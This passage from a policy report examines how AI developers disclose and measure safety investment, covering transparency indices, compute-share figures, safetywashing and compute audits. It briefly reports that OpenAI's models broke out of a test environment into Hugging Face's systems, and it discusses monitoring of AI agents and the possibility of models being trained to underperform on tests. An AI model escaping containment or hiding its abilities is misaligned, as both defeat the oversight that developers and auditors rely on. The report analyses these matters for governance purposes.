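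A lab that really did run only three tests will face the same suspicion unless it can prove how many it ran. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself, for example by running the same tests on its own systems.

A developer could be similarly selective about safety spending, publishing the share it spends on safety only after quarters when that share was high. Its reports would be more believable if it committed in advance to a definition of safety spending and a publication schedule, although outsiders would still have to trust the numbers.

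### Whether buyers reward safety

Unravelling also depends on a developer losing something when outsiders think badly of its safety. Customers are one possible source of that pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies, which lose money through penalties or a damaged reputation if their chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer. In the main version of the model, the provider bears no accident costs, so it invests in safety only because the agencies will pay more for a safer language model.

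Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each can gain an advantage over the others by reducing its own accident costs. The provider may invest too little, because it must bargain over its fees and keeps only part of what its work saves the agencies.

Tsoy's formulas show how large the shortfall can be. Suppose the agencies pay a flat subscription, and 100 of the provider's training examples help an agency as much as 10 of its own. A provider with half the bargaining power then does only about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, at least while the agencies also do some safety training themselves. A legal minimum level of safety can raise investment, but a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

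The model offers limited reassurance about frontier developers. Tsoy considers everyday errors, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks, many of whose victims would not be customers. Tsoy also assumes that the competing firms are identical and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Most importantly for disclosure, the agencies in the model know before they negotiate how much the provider has invested in safety, while real buyers generally do not.

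*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that standardised disclosures could fill this gap by letting insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors take AI risk into account. It cites insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers may refuse to cover companies with poor security and may charge less to those that improve it.

Tomei and colleagues also note that some AI companies have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses, to keep up their sales. An indemnity can act as a costly signal because it costs a company more when its product causes more of those losses. But it does not cover harm to people outside the contract, and Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

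### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies that build large general-purpose models. Each company gets one point for every item it discloses from a list of 100. Two researchers score every item independently, and the company can then respond. The index measures openness, so a company could score well by disclosing poor safety practices.

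The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall is partly due to changes in the test, because 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers made some of the others stricter. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but didn't in 2025. The number of companies that agreed to write their own reports for the index also fell, from 14 to 7. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information.

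Companies disclosed least about the resources behind their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points in this category. One of the 34 points is for explaining how the company divides compute among the teams that build and release its model, which is the closest the index comes to scoring disclosure of a safety share.

The scores do not look like the result of unravelling. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and a gap that wide would be unlikely to last if companies lost much by staying silent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy, which is a reporting cost of the kind Verrecchia described. Another said such transparency was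 not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices more directly. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averages the grades on a scale where an A is 4.0.

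| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four received lower grades in 2026 and only Meta improved. Several developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

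The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. A company could therefore improve its grade with a false statement that nobody caught.

In its survey, the institute also asked companies for a basic measure of safety investment, the number of full-time technical staff on their safety research teams. Only five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic, which received much higher grades, named their teams but didn't give their sizes. If unravelling were happening, the companies with the most to show would have given figures first. Anthropic did publish its compute split a few months later, but without outside verification.

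## Measuring safety investment in money, staff and compute

A developer can report its safety investment as an amount of money, a number of staff or a share of its compute. Each measure relies on different records and misses different parts of the work. Recent proposals mostly prefer compute because outsiders can check it more easily, but two developers' figures can be compared only if both count safety compute in the same way.

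### Money

Every company keeps payroll records, invoices and contracts. An auditor with access to them can check the totals against bank statements and suppliers' records. Money is also the broadest unit, since it can cover a safety researcher's salary, the chips the researcher uses and an outside testing firm's fee.

Accounts usually show what a company bought but not what it was for. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, the analysts relied on press reports and could not separate out staff costs. Even a complete breakdown of this kind would not show how much a company spends on safety, because safety spending is spread across all four categories.

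To calculate a developer's safety spending, someone has to decide how much of its shared costs to count. Suppose a developer pays its safety researchers $40 million a year and spends $120 million on things all its researchers share, such as offices, lawyers and the engineers who keep the computers running. If the safety team has a tenth of the researchers and uses a twentieth of the compute, its portion of the shared costs is $12 million by headcount or $6 million by compute. The developer could therefore truthfully report $40 million, $46 million or $52 million, even before adding the cost of any chips.

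Prices also differ between companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own very large fleets. The same experiment may therefore cost one developer market rent and another only the running costs of its parent's machines. Pay in company shares, which Epoch AI includes in its breakdown, is another complication. After a company's valuation rises, granting the same number of shares to the same researchers counts as a larger expense, even if they do no more safety work.

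### Staff

Personnel records are simpler than accounts. An auditor can compare a list of the safety team with the payroll, and outsiders can roughly estimate the team's size from professional profiles and papers' author lists. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that developers track how many researchers they have and how those researchers divide their time. They consider headcount relatively straightforward to track. Tracking time takes more effort, and they suggest that outside organisations could build software for it.

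A headcount depends heavily on job titles. A developer with 30 "safety researchers" who spend half their time improving products has the equivalent of 15 full-time safety staff. Another developer might have no safety team but ask 100 engineers to work on safety one day a week, which is equivalent to 20 full-time staff. Time records would correct for this, but they depend on staff reporting their time accurately, and staff may not want outsiders to read them. Chan and colleagues accept that privacy or commercial secrecy may justify showing some measurements only to auditors or governments.

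Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic's software also flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week for a closer look, and passes only the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Counting the reviewers would miss almost all of this oversight. Chan and colleagues add that nobody knows whether AI tools speed up safety teams as much as other teams, so two teams of the same size may do very different amounts of research.

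### Compute

Large computing clusters already run software that assigns jobs to chips, so a developer has some record of who used which machines and for how long. Dean and Larsen propose turning these records into a database that accounts for every chip-hour. For a research job, the company would log the owner, chip type, time, code and data. It would also log any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs that the job started. For a customer's use of a model, it would log the account, the model, the amount of text and whether that text was later used in training. It would also keep the conversation unless it had promised the customer not to. For a monitoring job, it would log the work being monitored.

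Such a database would give an auditor a lot to check, but one job can serve several purposes. If a developer trains a model on a mixture of programming problems and examples of refusing dangerous requests, the log will show a single block of chip-hours. Someone still has to decide how many of those hours, if any, count as safety investment.

Measuring compute also understates safety work that needs few chips. IT之家 reports that when Anthropic published its own figures, the company said safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute does not directly show how much effort goes into safety.

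### Why recent proposals prefer compute

The United Nations advisers point out that inspectors can measure compute in ways that include a chip's operations per second, its memory and the connections between devices. Anthropic gave ease of checking as a reason for publishing its compute split. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

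Dean and Larsen extend Lifland's argument about pacing rules to rules about safeguards. A company could ignore a required safeguard on some of its chips and hide or mislabel what those chips did, so requiring the company to account for all its compute would make the safeguard rule easier to enforce.

This is mainly an argument for measuring capability research, which needs a lot of chips, and it is less persuasive for safety investment. If rivals and regulators judged a developer only by its safety compute, the developer could run an enormous safety experiment when a small one would be just as informative. A second measure would help expose this, since a large increase in safety compute with no increase in safety staff would invite questions. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together, so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another.

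### Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026

Anthropic measured how it used compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 and published the results in September. It estimated that safety research took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute.

Anthropic called its estimate conservative because it excluded work that improved both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute for safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous uses. Both exclusions did lower the estimate. Dean and Larsen draw the line between safety and capability research in nearly the same place, since they treat research that makes models even slightly more capable as capability research. But the estimate could still be too high if staff labelled some experiments as pure safety research when they also improved the product.

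News reports disagree about what a second figure, about 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all research and development compute that went to AI-driven research, in which case it does not measure safety work. If IT之家 is right, safety gets a larger share of the AI-driven work than of the rest. For instance, if AI drove a quarter of the research by compute, safety would take 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the remainder. IT之家's version is somewhat more likely because its report is more detailed and came out within a day of the announcement. However, EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and its version of the figure would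 be the natural way to measure such a limit.

The safety share of compute in a single week is a poor guide to the share over a year because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute in a week, including 6 for safety and 40 for a training run that then ends. If the chips from that run sit idle the next week, the safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent without any additional safety work. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened the security of its research systems. The safety share for those two weeks would probably have looked unusually high.

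Anthropic also chose the week, sorted the work and calculated the result itself. It describes the measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent verification. It also says it would expect the numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing.

### OpenAI's two figures of 20 percent

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The wording left the amount unclear. The team might have expected to use a fifth of those chips at all times for four years, while OpenAI might have meant a fifth of one year's chip-hours spread over the four years, which is a quarter as much.

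Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported the same month that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts come from former staff and unnamed sources, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a record of the team's compute, so outsiders cannot work out how large the shortfall was.

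OpenAI's other 20 percent figure dates from August 2026, when it introduced a new system to monitor its riskiest work after its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin explains that the figure is the monitoring system's cost relative to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

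The figures from the two companies measure different things:

| Figure | Type of safety work | Percentage of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety research, without mixed work or classifiers | Research and development compute | One week in July 2026 |
| OpenAI, 20% (2023) | The work of one team | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years from July 2023 |
| OpenAI, 20% (2026) | Monitoring | Compute cost of the monitored work | From August 2026 |

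Converting the monitoring figure into a share of all compute requires knowing how much of its compute OpenAI monitors, which OpenAI would have to disclose. If it monitored 30 of every 100 units, monitoring would add 6 units, or 5.7 percent of the new total of 106. If it monitored all 100, monitoring would add 20 units, or 16.7 percent of the new total of 120. Under Anthropic's method, the same monitoring would probably add nothing to the safety share, because Anthropic counted research and left out classifiers. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures which company invests more in safety.

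Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published the share of its research compute used for safety, which it reported as 6 percent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have released an equivalent figure.

### How one company can report several shares

Dean and Larsen's illustrative company has more ways to state its safety share than the two given earlier. It uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent each for other research and misuse classifiers. If all the other research is safety research, the company can choose among at least four honest answers:

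| What counts as safety | Divided by | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Other research | Research compute | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |

The highest answer is nearly three times the lowest, although the company has not changed how it uses its chips. The other research may not all be about safety, because Dean and Larsen define it only as research with minimal effects on capability. That could include a study of how customers use the product.

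The choice of total also affects how large a change appears. Dean and Larsen give a second version of the table in which the company has slowed down. Capability research falls to 19 percent of all compute and other research rises to 11 percent, while most of the freed chips serve customers. Other research has nearly tripled as a share of all compute, but its share of research compute has grown more than sixfold, from 5.9 percent to about 37 percent, largely because the company is doing much less capability research.

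If safety compute is divided by all compute, the safety share falls when a product becomes popular and the company rents more chips to serve its customers, even though the research has not changed. Research compute is the better total for judging how a developer weighs safety against capability, but all compute is harder to manipulate because the company cannot improve its share by relabelling research as something else.

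A share doesn't show the absolute amount of safety work. The invented developer from earlier used 5 million of its 50 million research chip-hours for safety. If it uses 12 million out of 200 million a year later, its safety compute has more than doubled, but its safety share has fallen from 10 to 6 percent. The developer could announce a record investment in safety, a critic could reply that safety had become a lower priority, and both would be right. The larger amount matters for whether researchers have enough compute for a particular experiment. The falling share matters more if the amount of safety work a developer needs grows with its capability research, which has gone from 45 million to 188 million chip-hours.

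Growth on this scale is realistic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that grew this much while cutting safety from 10 percent of that spending to 1 percent would still spend about nine times as much on safety as before.

Publishing both the share and the amount would resolve the ambiguity, but it would also let rivals work out how much capability research the developer does. Reporting the growth of safety work instead of the amount would not avoid this. If the invented developer announced that its safety hours had grown 2.4 times while their share of its research compute fell from 10 to 6 percent, a rival could calculate that its research compute had quadrupled. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on how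 compute is distributed confidentially and perhaps release only totals for the whole industry.

### Accounting rules that would make figures comparable

Developers would first need to agree on what the report covers. The simplest solution is to publish every category separately, including customer service, classifiers and idle machines, so that readers can calculate whichever share they want. Companies that do much besides AI should divide their safety compute by the compute used to develop and run frontier models, whichever part of the company operates it. If Google instead divided DeepMind's safety compute by everything in Google's data centres, including the machines behind search and video, its share would look far smaller than Anthropic's.

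The developers should also all report on the same dates, with no gaps between periods, so that none can pick a flattering week. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. An annual average alongside it would even out the effect of large training runs. When a company changes a definition, it should recalculate its earlier figures, as companies do in their financial accounts, so that the change can't be mistaken for an increase in safety investment.

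Converting hours on different chips to a common unit can change the result more than any of this. Suppose a safety team uses 10 million hours on H100s while the capability teams use 40 million hours on a newer chip. Without conversion, the safety share is 20 percent. If the new chip counts as two H100s, because it does twice as many operations per second, the share is 10 million out of 90 million hours, or about 11 percent. If it counts as four, because it does four times as many of the simpler operations that some AI models can run on, the share falls to about 6 percent. Dean and Larsen would require each company to publish its conversion ratios. Readers could then recalculate the shares, but comparing companies would be easier if they all used the same ratios.

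Compute reports need to list idle chip time separately. Otherwise, a developer could reserve 1,000 chips for its safety team for a week, use them half the time and report 168,000 chip-hours of safety research when only 84,000 took place. Counting only the hours that chips spend running jobs avoids this, as long as the developer counts capability teams' hours the same way.

Finally, the report has to cover all the chips a developer uses, including those it rents. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so a report limited to chips they own would leave out most of their work. Cloud providers should exclude the machines they rent out, or an industry total would count the same chips twice. Work by partners is harder to assign. A developer might pay one firm to test its models for dangerous abilities and another to generate training data, both on chips that are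 missing from the developer's own logs. If the developer counts the testing as safety work, it should also count the data generation as capability research, and support both figures with the firms' job records.

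## Telling safety research from capability research

Developers could agree on every rule for counting chip-hours and still report different safety shares for the same work, because someone has to decide which jobs are safety research. One project can make a model both safer and more useful, and the developer knows much more about the project than an auditor does. Some proposals from 2026 would count doubtful work as capability research, one would require developers to publish whatever work they count as safety research, and another would have auditors estimate how much the safety work adds to capability.

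### Why one project can be both

People usually define safety research by its purpose, which is to reduce risk, and capability research by its effect, which is a more capable model. A project can easily be both.

Some safety work overlaps with capability research more than others. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes safety progress (getting better at developing new levels of AI capability safely) from risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a development is). Safety progress often means better control over what a model does, which customers will also pay for. Risk evaluation mostly measures a model without changing it.

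Training from human feedback is probably the hardest case to classify. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. The same training run can teach the model to refuse requests for instructions on making a poison and to program better, if people mark down answers that give such instructions and answers with bugs in their code.

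Interpretability research studies the internal computations that produce a model's output. A team might find an internal signal that appears when the model gives an answer it has reason to treat as false, and build an alarm triggered by it. Another team could use the same methods to find out why the model loses track of long tasks, and fix the problem.

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a company's network. Running the tests doesn't change the model. But testers want to know what the model can do at its best, so they may write better instructions and build better tools for it, which could also improve a product.

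A developer monitors AI agents by having a second model read what each agent is doing and raise an alert if the agent does something harmful. The monitor may also catch ordinary mistakes, which the developer can then train its next model to avoid.

An auditor can more easily see what a project's chips did than why. Gan cites earlier work showing that a cloud provider can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Suppose a log shows that a team trained the same model 30 times with different reward settings. The team says it was looking for settings that make the model less deceptive, and the auditor confirms that the code measures deception. The team also knows that one of the settings made the model better at programming and that the product group has asked for a copy.

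Sometimes even the developer doesn't know how to classify a project when the report is due. A finding about deception might go unused for six months before an engineer notices that it makes training cheaper.

### Counting doubtful work as capability research

Dean and Larsen count any work with a capability benefit as capability research, so an auditor who finds such a benefit does not have to weigh it against the safety benefit. The category includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of this work.

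Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the boundary precisely. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute labelled as something else. Their wording leaves some room for argument, because the category for other research allows "minimal" effects on capability. An interpretability study that improved the product very slightly could go in either category.

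Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a more detailed definition. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use for "capabilities activities", and they set three aims for the definition:

- Substantially limiting these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- The limit should still work if companies change or redescribe their activities to avoid it.
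- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three aims. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also want people outside the companies to have access to the models, since this spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition leaves some activities out of the capability total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest removing one or both of these exemptions if auditors find them too hard to apply.

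They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Suppose a company may use 40 of its 100 units of compute for capability research. If an auditor wrongly counts 5 units of pure safety research towards the limit, the company can do only 35 units of capability research unless it cuts that safety research. If the auditor instead overlooks 5 units of capability research, the company can do 45 units, an eighth more than the limit. The second mistake is also likely to grow, because a company that finds a label auditors accept as safety research can use it for more projects.

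Westover and Sheffield also think it doesn't matter how the definition treats activities that use very little compute. An auditor could then ignore a small interpretability study and focus on the few projects that use most of the chips.

This approach suits a limit on capability research better than a minimum for safety research. Under a minimum, a developer would get no credit for human-feedback training that prevented a lot of harm, because the training also improved the product. The developer would then have a reason to choose safety projects with no commercial use over projects that reduce risk more.

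Some of the compute outside the capability total may also be used for narrow product development, such as adapting a model to one customer's billing system, rather than for safety research.

### Publishing whatever counts as safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that mostly avoids the need to tell safety research from capability research. A developer would have to use a minimum fraction of its compute for research whose code and results it publishes, or donate that compute to outside safety non-profits. An auditor would check that the developer had published the work, and would not have to decide whether it was safety research.

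The rule relies on developers not wanting to give useful discoveries to their rivals. Suppose an experiment that would make models better at programming costs a developer 10 units. If the developer keeps the result secret, it gains 15 units, 12 from customers who switch from rival models and 3 from people who start using AI because it has improved. The developer's profit is then 5 units.

If the developer has to publish, its rivals adopt the improvement too without spending anything, and customers have no reason to switch. The developer has still spent 10 units but gains only 3, so it loses 7. It would therefore rather run the experiment on compute whose results it can keep secret. If it did use the published compute for product research, anyone could notice by reading the code.

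The incentive is weaker if the developer has to meet a minimum, because it must then spend the 10 units on some kind of published research. It must choose between the programming experiment and a safety experiment that costs the same. If it expects to gain only 1 unit from the safety experiment, it still does better with the programming experiment, which brings in 3. Publication removes most of the reward for capability research but gives the developer no new reason to value safety research. The developer would also gain more than its rivals from some published discoveries, such as a training method that works best on the chips it already has.

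The AI Futures Project raises a different objection to its own rule. Requiring developers to publish all the code and outputs would make the rule easier to enforce, but developers might then keep their most advanced systems out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing how those systems work. A team studying how to monitor AI agents, for instance, might use an old model and a simplified set of tools. Other researchers could check the results, but the monitor might fail on the agents the company uses.

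The AI Futures Project therefore suggests introducing the rule in stages. The minimum would start at around 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm if developers used it all for capability research. Developers would have to publish all results and all code, except code exempted in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would have full access to the original records and make sure that developers published any capability progress. Once the system was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the minimum could rise to perhaps 25 percent.

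These exceptions bring back some of the difficulty the rule was meant to avoid. An auditor who receives a request to withhold code has to judge whether the code contains a capability advance, though only for the disputed parts of a project. The exceptions would also have to cover more than trade secrets, because a developer that published every detail of a test for weapons knowledge could help the people it was worried about.

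### Estimating the capability gain

Under a third approach, which the AI Futures Project considers competitive with publication, a developer would keep its safety research private and auditors would check that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capability insights from the research in its frontier models. The required safety share would depend on this gain.

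The AI Futures Project does not specify whether a larger gain should raise or lower the required share. Its projections of how compute rules would slow AI progress assume that a developer uses 70 percent of its compute to serve customers, 25 percent for published safety research and 5 percent for capability research. They also assume that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research would. Under these assumptions, half of the developer's effective capability research would come from compute labelled as safety.

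If auditors found that the safety research contributed twice this much, the effective total would rise from 10 to 15 percent. A regulator could bring it back to 10 percent by halving the safety requirement and directing the freed chips to serving customers. It could instead keep the full safety requirement and ban the remaining capability research.

Gan's results suggest that this estimate is useful. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by committing to a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. If it does, the regulator needs to know by how much, because the size of that effect changes how much it would lose under each possible rule.

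An auditor could estimate how much a single method improves a model's abilities by having the developer train two small models, one with the method and one without, and comparing them. This would require a good measure of ability, and one candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers commit to limits based partly on this measure.

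Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but argues it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as helpful assistants. Training from human feedback is part of that stage, so a new feedback method could greatly improve the product without changing the loss.

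The AI Futures Project instead suggests combining many tests, including some private ones that developers cannot prepare for. A developer might still train its models to do badly on the tests. To detect this, auditors could give the models extra training on the tested tasks and see whether hidden abilities appeared. The tests work better for whole models than for single projects, since a new model combines many changes. An improvement measured on small models might also disappear or become much bigger on a large one.

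### The four projects under each rule

The rules would probably classify the four borderline projects as follows:

| Project | Any capability benefit counts as capability | Published work counts as safety | Auditors estimate the capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Capability, because it also makes the product more useful | Safety if published, but developers would want to keep their methods secret | Safety only if the auditors accept its purpose, with a large estimated gain |
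| Interpretability | Safety, unless the findings help to improve models | Safety, and fairly easy to publish | Safety, with a gain that may become clear only later |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Safety, unless the developer uses the results to improve models | Safety, with hazardous details withheld | Safety, usually with a small gain |
| Monitoring of agents | Safety, unless the developer trains models on the records | Safety for published research, but the daily records are mostly too sensitive to publish | Safety, with a larger gain if the developer trains on the records |

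Human-feedback training is the easiest work to classify as either safety or capability research, and it can use a lot of compute, so a comparison of two developers' safety shares could depend mainly on how each classified it. Routine monitoring protects people directly but produces little research to publish, so a regulator might do better to give it a separate requirement.

### Safetywashing and spending targets

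Researchers had found a similar problem in safety tests before anyone proposed these rules. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are safer in some distinct way or just more capable. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a capability score, based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results of each test on a common scale and then calculated a weighted sum:

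capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's scaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weights that best separate the models. For the 26 chat models in the study, this score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and zero means they have no consistent relationship. They considered correlations below 40 percent low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, and the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent.

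Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent. Some of the best models without chat training scored higher on MT-Bench than many models that had it.

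These results show that a developer could raise its score on a supposed safety test by training a larger model. They do not rule out a safety benefit from training on human feedback, because both tests mainly reward helpful answers and may miss the rare failures that matter most. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation would not prove that a safety test was good. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

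Ren and colleagues wanted to define AI safety as a set of research goals that measurements could separate from general capability. They found it hard to predict which safety tests would be distinct from capability, and plausible arguments often led to wrong predictions. An auditor who classifies projects from their descriptions could make similar mistakes. Two years later, Westover and Sheffield concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and aimed for one that companies would find hard to exploit.

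Developers can safetywash to meet a safety investment target without using test scores, by relabeling research they already do. Suppose a developer uses 50 million chip-hours for research, including 3 million for safety, and a new rule requires it to use 10 percent for safety. It could make up the missing 2 million hours by relabeling human-feedback training as safety research, without changing what it runs on its chips.

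If the rule excluded such training, the developer could move 2 million hours from capability research to a needlessly large repeat of an existing safety study. It could also use them for new safety projects chosen mainly for their commercial by-products. To show that the extra hours had worked, it could point to a higher score on a test like MT-Bench, although a more capable model would probably have scored higher anyway.

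Publication would expose the pointless repetition, and estimates of capability gain would help reveal projects with large commercial by-products. Relabelling is harder to prevent because it can happen without a deliberate lie. Dean and Larsen warn that once a company has a target to meet, its staff may classify doubtful projects in whichever way helps meet it. They recommend that auditors sample projects and that each report explicitly state that the company has not counted capability research as anything else. A manager who had to approve that statement would have a reason to check the doubtful projects beforehand.

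## Auditing a declared split of compute

In November 2026, Lifland, Dean and Larsen published a procedure for auditing how a developer divides its compute among research, customers and other uses. Lifland explains that such an audit has to establish that the compute the auditor can see did what the developer claims, and that the developer has no other compute.

Finding undeclared compute mostly requires locating chips, while checking declared compute requires reading records and judging what they show. The second task would be difficult even if the auditor knew where every chip was, which we assume for now.

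### From job logs to a published split

The procedure starts with a database of every job the developer runs. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, one entry is a research job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The entry gives the job's owner, code and dataset, so an auditor could read the code and question the owner. Another entry is a misuse monitor that processed 41 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with. One customer entry also lists 41 million tokens, presumably because the monitor read that customer's traffic. An auditor could compare such entries to check the database. If a monitor were recorded as reading twice as much traffic as the customers sent, at least one entry would be wrong.

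The database also covers internal inference, which means running models for the company's own use, such as testing models, running coding agents for staff, and generating the practice attempts that models learn from in reinforcement learning. An auditor could use the links between jobs to trace an AI agent's work to the experiments it ran. The published example has no separate line for internal inference, so readers would not learn how much of the research AI agents did, although the auditor could work it out.

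If the developer has promised not to keep a customer's conversations, the auditor could confirm that the traffic came from the customer's account but not what the customer used it for.

The developer next converts hours on different chips to one unit. An auditor could test a conversion ratio by timing the same job on both kinds of chip. Deciding what to count is harder, because companies have few shared rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only one openly available set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, a collaboration between major technology companies. The paper's own first principle is to count all the compute a project uses, although the paper, like the Forum, would allow some practical approximations.

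AI classifiers and human staff then separate the jobs that benefit capability at all from those that don't. The auditor could run a separate classifier on the same records and have people examine any jobs it sorts differently. Customer traffic that the developer later trains on also counts towards capability, which brings capability's share of all compute in Dean and Larsen's example to 66 percent.

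Finally, the developer estimates how much of its compute was idle. In the example, idle chips make up 7 percent of the total, nearly twice the 4 percent that goes to research with little effect on capability. If the developer counted all compute missing from the job log as idle, any work left out of the log would be counted as idle too, so the auditor needs records from the machines themselves that show when they were working.

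Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the resulting split every two weeks. An auditor would need to see far more than the public at each step:

| Step | What the auditor needs to see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Logging jobs | The whole database, including code, datasets and stored conversations | An overview of the method |
| Converting chips | Hours on each type of chip and the evidence for each ratio | The ratios |
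| Classifying jobs | Every label and the records behind it | The total for each category and descriptions of about 30 projects |
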